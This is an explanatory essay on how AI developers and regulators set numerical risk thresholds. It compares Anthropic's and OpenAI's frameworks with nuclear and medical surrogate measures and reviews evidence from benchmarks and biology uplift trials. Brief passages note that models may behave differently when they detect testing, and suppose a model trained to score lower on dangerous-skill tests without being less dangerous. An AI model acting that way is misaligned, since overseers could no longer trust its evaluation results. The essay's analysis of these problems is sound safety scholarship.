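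OpenAI applied a verbal threshold to its model Astra. Based on test results and expert assessments, it first concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026 after further tests, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework.

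### Numbers for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two alternative tests. Its models meet the cost test if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. For example, if those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the test. Anthropic does not explain in the policy why it chose 5.

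The pace test concerns how fast models are improving. It requires AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate, meaning two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient. These multiply to an effective increase of 9 times. Two such years would bring

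9 × 9 = 81 times,

so a developer that doubled its rate of progress would achieve an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the rate therefore squares the yearly increase.

Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

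Anthropic has revised this test twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher, and chose twice the progress. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. In the same changelog, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

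METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR estimated that the speed-up in progress was only 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It used an index that combines benchmark scores to compare progress before and after October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

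The estimate is just under the threshold, and the interval extends well to either side. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the estimate is for what METR called "well specified tasks", which are the tasks that benchmarks can score. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the NRC's rule of comparing the mean with the limit, so a best estimate of 1.9 could reasonably support either conclusion about whether the threshold has been crossed.

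Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. These details come from the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On November 9 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on the new model's safety tests. The company did not think the model met the threshold, but was uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

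The two statements are compatible, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. If Anthropic waited for a doubling to appear in benchmark scores, it would be acting after the research that caused it. But outsiders have difficulty checking an expectation. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR could not publish some of the forecasts it saw.

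OpenAI's framework also has a numerical test for this danger. One way for a model to reach the Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. A threefold speedup in a company's progress would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, although the baselines differ, so the two are not strictly comparable. Neither company has published a calculation that connects its threshold to an amount of harm.

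### How "significantly help" became 2.8

For weapons, the numbers come from tests. Early versions of Anthropic's policy also contained numbers, including a safety buffer. Anthropic's tests were meant to ensure that a model would still be below a dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective computation. After a year, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it removed the buffer and stopped committing to particular tests in advance. Instead, it would argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Numerical cut-offs then appeared in the system cards.

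The clearest example is in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could significantly help a novice with a biological weapon, a question worded nearly the same as the current threshold. It ran a trial in which volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. A control group could use the internet, and other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a list of key steps.

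Anthropic used two cut-offs for the result, both of which it said came from a simple quantitative model of the risk. An uplift of 5 times or more in the probability of success would mean significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The implications of a result between the two were unclear.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
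| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic could have declared the risk from Opus 4 acceptable under its own lower cut-off, but it decided that the result was too close to the cut-off and that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. It released Opus 4 with those protections as a precaution and released the smaller Sonnet 4 under its existing standard.

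The caution was sensible because the uplift could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold. The groups were small and individual scores varied widely. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, and the Opus 4 group had still averaged 63 percent, the uplift would have been about 2.9.

The test's scale also limited the uplift it could show. No group could score more than 100 percent, so with the control group at 25 percent, the largest possible uplift was 4. The trial could not have reached the upper cut-off of 5 even if the model had given every volunteer a perfect plan. The cut-offs also applied to the probability of success, whereas the trial measured the quality of written plans for one stage of an attack, so the two were not in the same units.

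### What the newest system cards use

Anthropic now treats its most capable models as past the threshold for known weapons, so it has changed its trials to test whether they have also crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials in biology, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and several automated tests. An outside summary of the card's risk evaluations, *Section 2*, notes that the company had put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

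In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision, urged Anthropic to develop new tests for this threshold with third parties and to run larger trials with people. As far as the reviewers knew, the company had introduced no new automated test for novel weapons since May, although it had since released more capable models. The card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Commenting on the card's biology trials in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that it was unclear what number would have triggered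 the threshold.

This change has a reasonable defence. A precise cut-off can conceal a poor match between a test and the thing it represents, as the Opus 4 trial shows, and no single trial covers everything that a rare expert does. Anthropic argues in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But without published cut-offs, outsiders lose a way to catch a developer changing its mind. In 2025 anyone could see that 2.53 was below 2.8 and ask why Anthropic had added safeguards anyway. If a later model's uplift is higher than its developer hoped, and the developer never published a cut-off, nobody can tell whether it has raised the level it considers acceptable.

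### The EU Code's acceptance criteria

The EU has tried to get developers to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, Measure 4.1 requires a developer to judge acceptability using measurable tiers defined in its safety framework. These must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

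The Code requires developers to define the tiers by model capabilities, which are a proxy for harm. Developers may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), but may not rely on these alone. They can use another kind of criterion only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk, and never for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

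The developer must then justify why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that might fail. This is close to asking for a surrogate, since a good justification would have to connect the tier to some level of risk. But the Code doesn't set that level, so each developer chooses both its tiers and the risk they are supposed to represent, whereas NRC gave its staff a limit on deaths to work back from.

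It's debatable whether "significantly help" is measurable in the Code's sense. A trial can measure help, but "significantly" needs a number to compare the result with. Developers have responded to the new laws partly by writing additional documents. Anthropic uses separate compliance frameworks for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

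In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative limit on risk. The scores predate the frameworks' 2026 versions and measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do.

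### Which numbers came from a limit on harm

European lawmakers chose 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a rough way to identify the most advanced models of the time. This and the other compute figures were not derived from an acceptable probability of harm. The factor of 5 in cost and the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's policy describe how far automation has gone. Anthropic reasoned that very fast progress could bring on all the other dangers quickly, which justifies having a threshold but not any particular value. The same is true of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm but gives no probability for it that could be divided to derive a threshold.

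The cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 in the Opus 4 trial come closest to being surrogates, because Anthropic derived them from a model of risk. They fall short because the card gave no figure for the acceptable level of risk. Uplift is a ratio, so a limit on it permits more additional harm when the initial risk is higher. Suppose that without the AI model, the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 a year, an average of 100 deaths a year. If every attacker gets an uplift of 2.8 times, the average rises to 280, so the cut-off permits 180 additional deaths a year. If the original chance is 1 in 1,000, it permits 1,800.

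## When a stand-in measure is a valid surrogate for harm

Even if Anthropic had derived its cut-offs for Opus 4 from a stated limit on deaths, the cut-offs could still have failed to protect anyone. A cut-off that is right for one AI model or reactor can be wrong for the next, and harm may occur in a way the measure doesn't count. The conditions for a surrogate to work are easy to write down for nuclear power, and medicine has the clearest example of what happens when they aren't met.

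### Three conditions

The calculation behind the core damage limit multiplied F, the frequency of core damage, by c, the chance that a neighbour then dies of cancer. It left out B, the neighbour's yearly risk of the same kind of death from everything else at the plant. With B included, the total risk is

F × c + B.

If L is the limit on core damage and G the limit on the risk of death, a plant that meets L is certain to meet G as long as

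L × c<sub>max</sub> + B<sub>max</sub> ≤ G,

where c<sub>max</sub> and B<sub>max</sub> are the highest values that c and B could take. (If both could be at their highest at once, nothing weaker will do.) In words, the guarantee needs three things:

1. The surrogate counts every important path to the harm, so that B is small.
2. Analysts know c, or at least a value that it can't exceed.
3. That value holds for the system they are judging, as well as for the one they studied.

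The NRC's limit on cancer deaths covers all of a plant's operation, including routine releases and accidents in the pool that holds used fuel. Neither involves core damage, so both belong in B. With the NRC's numbers, a plant exactly at the core damage limit uses 0.4 in a million of the permitted 2 in a million, which leaves 1.6 in a million for B.

A surrogate can be valid without tracking harm closely. Suppose one plant has a core damage frequency of 9 in 100,000 and a c of 1 in 10,000, and a second has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a c of 4 in 1,000. Core damage is a ninth as likely at the second plant, but the resulting cancer risk is more than four times as high. Ranking the plants by core damage frequency would put them in the wrong order, yet both are well within the limit on deaths, as meeting L guarantees. The guarantee works in only one direction, since a plant can exceed L and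 still meet G.

So a surrogate can support a sound limit even when it correlates poorly with harm. It is also a mistake to trust a surrogate just because the correlation is good, and doing so has caused deaths.

### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Some heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

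The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms. It had recruited 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). Doctors first checked whether any of three drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, and one did in 1,727 patients (75 percent). Researchers randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo in the main part of the trial, so everyone who took a drug in that part had already done well on the surrogate.

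The results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

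*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an article on the interim results, reports that earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the danger. The danger was hard to see because heart patients die fairly often anyway, so a doctor has little reason to blame a drug for any one death. The excess deaths show up only in comparison with similar patients not taking the drug.

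Extra beats did correlate with sudden death, but the correlation described people who naturally had many or few of them, whereas the drugs also affected the heart in some way besides suppressing extra beats. Some of the additional deaths were from shock after another heart attack rather than from arrhythmia. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the additional deaths.

*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a 2025 review, lists similar failures. For example, fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures. An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a model to do worse on a test of dangerous skills. Low scores may well correlate with low danger among models without such training, but the training might lower the score without reducing the danger.

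### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that researchers should call a measure a surrogate only if it meets a strict criterion. A measure is a surrogate for death, for example, if a valid test of whether two treatments differ in their effect on the measure is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on deaths.

To make this usable he proposed two criteria. Let λ be the death rate at time t, S a patient's history on the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. The criteria are

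λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S) and λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t).

The inequality only requires the surrogate to carry some information about the risk of death, which is roughly what a correlation shows. The equation is harder to satisfy, because it requires that once a doctor knows a patient's history of extra heartbeats, knowing which pill the patient took gives no further information about the chance of death. The equation fails if a treatment causes or prevents deaths other than through its effect on the surrogate. If the equation had held in the arrhythmia trial, and fewer extra beats meant less risk, the patients on the drugs would have died less often than those on placebo.

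A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice's examples include smoking habits, which could stand in for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer. He doubted that anyone would find a measure that could replace a given outcome in every trial.

The equation can be hard to satisfy even for one purpose. Prentice considered comparing screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out kill hardly anyone, but narrow enough that a woman's risk of death after such a diagnosis doesn't depend on whether she had been screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

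A numerical limit can work even if c differs between systems, which would violate Prentice's equation, as long as the highest value of c is low enough. But calculating the limit requires the size of the effect, and Prentice's criteria establish only whether a treatment affects deaths. He deliberately left out the size because a qualitative link is easier to establish.

The criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are binary. They are also difficult to check, as Molenberghs (2002) notes. Researchers need data on both the surrogate and deaths, and if they find no effect of treatment after accounting for the surrogate, their trial may have been too small to detect one.

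### How drug regulators use surrogates now

American law has looser requirements for surrogates than Prentice's, and it distinguishes two grades of evidence. According to FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the US Food and Drug Administration can give a drug traditional approval if the surrogate "is known to predict clinical benefit". LDL cholesterol meets this standard for drugs that lower it. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the drug can get accelerated approval, and its manufacturer must then run trials to confirm that patients benefit. The removal of amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease meets only this lower standard.

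The agency decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, depending on the disease, the patients, how the drug works and what other treatments exist. For example, a company may use bone density, the measure at issue with fluoride, to show that a drug works in men with osteoporosis, but only after showing that the drug prevents spinal fractures in women past menopause. The agency also stops accepting a surrogate for accelerated approval if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit.

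*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and that half of these became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. But in 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. Later that year Congress let the agency require companies to have such trials under way before approval, and made it easier to withdraw drugs that fail them.

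Many accepted surrogates still have little evidence behind them. Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, according to Emory University, where he works. They found no meta-analysis of trials for 59 percent of the surrogates, and few of the rest had strong evidence of a link to patients' health, as MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reported. Many confirmatory trials also measure surrogates instead of benefits to patients, according to AJMC.

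In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that lets companies seek accelerated approval by showing that more patients have no detectable cancer cells left. This surrogate has a numerical cut-off, since the test must be able to find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones. Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals* reports that the agency's advisers had backed the measure after two meta-analyses linked it to longer survival without the disease getting worse, which is itself a surrogate for how long patients live. The FDA excluded maintenance treatment because it had too little evidence there.

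Medical researchers can tolerate some weak surrogates because they can later count deaths. The arrhythmia trial needed fewer than 1,500 patients and ten months to show that a surrogate was bad, since 3 percent of the placebo group died in that time. Nobody can run such a trial for a limit on accidents that should happen once in 10,000 years. For rare disasters, the case for a surrogate has to rest on understanding the paths to harm and on a cautious value of c.

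### Seven guidelines that pull against each other

The NRC's advisory committee had practical requirements for surrogates as well as logical ones. When the Commission approved the plan to define a large release, it told its staff to keep seven of the committee's guidelines in mind, according to NRC's history. Each subordinate goal should:

1. be consistent with the level above
2. not be so conservative that it creates a new policy
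3. be simpler than the level above
4. provide a basis for ensuring that plants meet the safety goals
5. apply broadly
6. be understandable to the public
7. fit the way analysts currently do risk assessments.

The need for assurance conflicts with the ban on new policy. To be sure of protecting everyone, regulators have to set the limit at G ÷ c<sub>max</sub>, which is stricter than the health objectives require at any plant where c is lower. The committee wanted both assurance and no new policy, and in 1987 it had told the staff to leave enough margin for the weaknesses of risk analysis.

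Applying one limit to many plants makes the conflict worse. If c is ten times higher at the worst site than at the best, a limit that protects people at the worst site is ten times stricter than the best site needs. The range of c is likely to widen as the limit covers more kinds of plant. Regulators could reduce this unneeded strictness by calculating c separately for each plant, but that would require the full risk assessment the surrogate was meant to avoid, and the surrogate goal would no longer be simpler than the goal above it.

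A measure that fits current practice may also not apply broadly. Analysts learned their methods mainly on large water-cooled reactors, so the measures that best fit their practice, such as core damage, were also the most closely tied to that design. A limit on fuel melting would make no sense in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid.

The Commission had already decided in 1990 that subordinate goals should be the same for all reactors of one class, such as water-cooled reactors, but could differ between classes. A class with a different way of containing radioactive material, for example, might need a different containment goal. Setting goals by class helps if c is similar throughout a class, but reactor size also matters, and it can vary widely within a class.

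### A large reactor's limit on a 5-megawatt reactor

Suppose NRC applies its usual core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 per year to a microreactor with a thermal power of 5 megawatts, the size White mentions. The value of c used to set that limit came from Surry, a reactor with 488 times the thermal power (2,441 megawatts).

As a first estimate, assume that the amount of radioactive material in the core is proportional to power, that the same fraction escapes in the worst accident, and that the weather and the neighbours are the same. Each neighbour's dose is then 488 times smaller. If the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, so is c:

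0.004 ÷ 488 ≈ 8.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

| | Surry | Microreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer death given core damage, c | 4 in 1,000 | 8 in a million |
| Yearly risk at the core damage limit | 4 in 10 million | 8 in 10 billion |
| How far this is below the health objective | 5 times | 2,400 times |
| Core damage that would just meet the objective | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 4 years |

A plant that meets the limit is still guaranteed to meet the health objective, but the limit is far stricter than the objective requires, so under the committee's guidelines it has become a new policy.

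The first estimate could be too high or too low. White points out that some advanced fuels, made of coated particles that each contain their own radioactive material, could greatly reduce the release. But a developer might put a microreactor in the middle of a town. If that made the average dose 50 times higher than the estimate, c would be about 4 in 10,000 and the risk at the limit would be about 4 in 100 million, still some 50 times below the objective.

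Prompt deaths behave differently because they occur only above a threshold dose. If the threshold is 150 rem to the bone marrow, someone near the microreactor would be in danger of prompt death only at a spot where the same accident at Surry would deliver 488 × 150, or about 73,000 rem. If nobody lives at such a spot, c is zero and G ÷ c gives no limit. The microreactor also could not have a large early release as NRC's staff define it, so its LERF would be zero however badly it was built.

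Applying a limit derived for the microreactor to Surry would be dangerous. The microreactor's limit would allow core damage once in 4 years, and at Surry that frequency would put the risk of cancer death at about 1 in 1,000 per year, 488 times the objective. Anyone applying a limit to a new system first needs to know at least whether c is higher or lower there.

It would be rash, though, to let the microreactor's core melt every four years. The 1986 policy also gives reasons other than health for preventing severe core damage, which can erode public confidence and destabilise the industry. In addition, a limit on each reactor permits more accidents as the industry builds more reactors. It would take 488 microreactors to match Surry's power, and if each just met the usual limit, one of them would suffer core damage about every 20 years. If they all stood on one site, the neighbours' total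 risk of cancer death would be 4 in 10 million a year, the same as from Surry at its limit.

One alternative is to drop the surrogate and apply the health objectives directly. NRC's staff drafted a rule for new kinds of reactor that would have made the objectives a condition of a licence for the first time. The Commission rejected this in March 2024, partly because it thought the requirement too inflexible, and told the staff to have each applicant propose a "comprehensive" measure of the plant's overall risk instead. An applicant could choose core damage frequency, the health objectives or something new, as long as NRC found it acceptable. This avoids applying Surry's c to a microreactor, but every applicant has to justify its own measure. White complained that the version of the rule NRC published for comment in October 2024 contained little about what a good justification would look like.

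## How well AI test scores predict harm

The NRC could estimate the chance that core damage at a large reactor would kill someone nearby. No one has a comparable figure for an AI model that scores well on a test of dangerous skills, so no one can show that the score meets the conditions for a valid surrogate. Researchers can still study each link between score and harm separately. For a high score to lead to harm, the score must reflect a real ability, the ability must be useful outside the test, it must help someone with a dangerous task, and that person must carry out the task. At each link, the score can overstate or understate the danger.

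### From test score to ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) looked for evidence of it in 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The articles introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded how the subject was defined, how the tasks were chosen and how the answers were scored.

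Only 53.4 percent of the articles in the review gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". A benchmark may be valid even if its makers published no evidence of validity. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately. The review covered mostly general subjects such as reasoning and coding, so it provides indirect evidence about tests of dangerous skills.

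Some of the faults it describes make models look more capable than they are. Test leakage occurs when a benchmark's questions are in a model's training data, so the model can recall the answer without being able to work it out. The risk of leakage was higher for the 38 percent of benchmarks that reused older benchmarks or human exams. Other faults make models look less capable. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, and a model that gets the format wrong loses marks even when its answer is correct.

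Choosing only hard questions also makes models look weak. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that models had passed 90 percent on popular older tests, which made those tests useless for telling the best models apart. The paper presents a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded any question that leading models could already answer. When the exam was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and OpenAI's best model, o1, scored 8 percent, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4 percent, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported. A developer that had set a threshold at 40 percent in early 2025 might have thought it had years to prepare.

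A high score on a single try can also overstate how reliably a model performs. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86 percent. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of vision, found failures that persisted across repeated tries. All eight of the models it first tested failed the same 16 percent of its 2,876 items in all three runs. For items on counting, the figure was 62 percent.

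How much unreliability reduces the danger depends on whether the user can recognise a wrong answer. Someone testing a piece of attack software can run it, see it fail and ask again, so one good answer in ten may be enough. Someone following a long procedure with no way to check the steps needs nearly all of them to be right. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a procedure of 20 steps comes out right only

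0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 54 percent of the time.

An AI model that passes an exam people find hard may fail one they find easier, though a person usually would pass both. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked eighteen Vietnamese school exams by how well students did and by how well each of several models did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and was not statistically significant for any of the models. Students found the 2025 mathematics exam the hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, while Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. Eighteen exams are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with an expert's score on one test has an expert's other skills.

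Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A high score is therefore likely to overstate how dependable a model is, and a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### From ability to useful work

Tests usually give a model all the information it needs, which real work often doesn't. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, gave 21 chatbots the details of 29 published medical cases in stages, as a doctor would learn them. With complete data, the chatbots reached the correct diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. But an exam made up of complete cases would have missed that, more than 80 percent of the time, they failed to produce an adequate list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms, which doctors use to decide what to test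 for.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures useful work more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent, even though models already outscored experts on many written tests. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

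These figures exclude work that falls below a professional standard but that a person could quickly fix. A criminal may also not need professional quality, since a clumsy phishing email succeeds if it fools one employee in a hundred.

Randomized trials can measure how people perform when they work with models. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent. The trial was small, and the participants had less to gain from help than most programmers because they knew their projects so well.

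METR began a larger trial with newer tools later that year. In February 2026 it reported that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but it considered the data unreliable. Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial missed the work AI helped with most. The first trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, such as the estimate by Anthropic's staff that a model made them about 12 times as productive.

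In 2025, test scores clearly overstated how much useful work models could do. The gap has since narrowed so quickly that anyone who discounts a 2026 score by the 2025 gap will probably underestimate the model.

### From ability to uplift in dangerous tasks

The most detailed evidence on uplift comes from biology, where written tests had suggested that models could help a great deal. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The experts averaged 22 percent, and later models scored between 55 and 61 percent (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

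*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this ability. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between problems with and without AI models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did programming tasks either with models or with the internet alone.

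Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. The difference matters when comparing the result with a cut-off such as the 2.8 in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28 percent, more than the experts.

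Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. The study was small, participants knew whether they had a model, and a few found some of the test questions online. Nearly 90 percent of those with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. So although it is common sense to give a model zero whenever it refuses to answer, as the researchers did on one set of problems, this understates what a persistent user could get from it.

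*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how much AI models help novices. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

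Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

| Study | What participants did | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

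The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect on single tasks is therefore unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

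*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) predicted the result. They expected models to more than double the success rate on the core tasks, from 12 percent in the internet group to 27 percent in the model group. Both forecasts were too high.

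One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans and their colleagues found another when they reread the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). One of the tasks began with a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having completed that step, but only 12 of them completed the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked.

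The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 percent. But the people with workable plans may also have been better in the laboratory, so the rest might have done worse even with the right plan. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, which suggests that a new trial could find more uplift.

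A larger study at Amazon shows how a test of a model's ability can produce a different result from a test of uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for an invented attack or, in the nuclear case, for smuggling material. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

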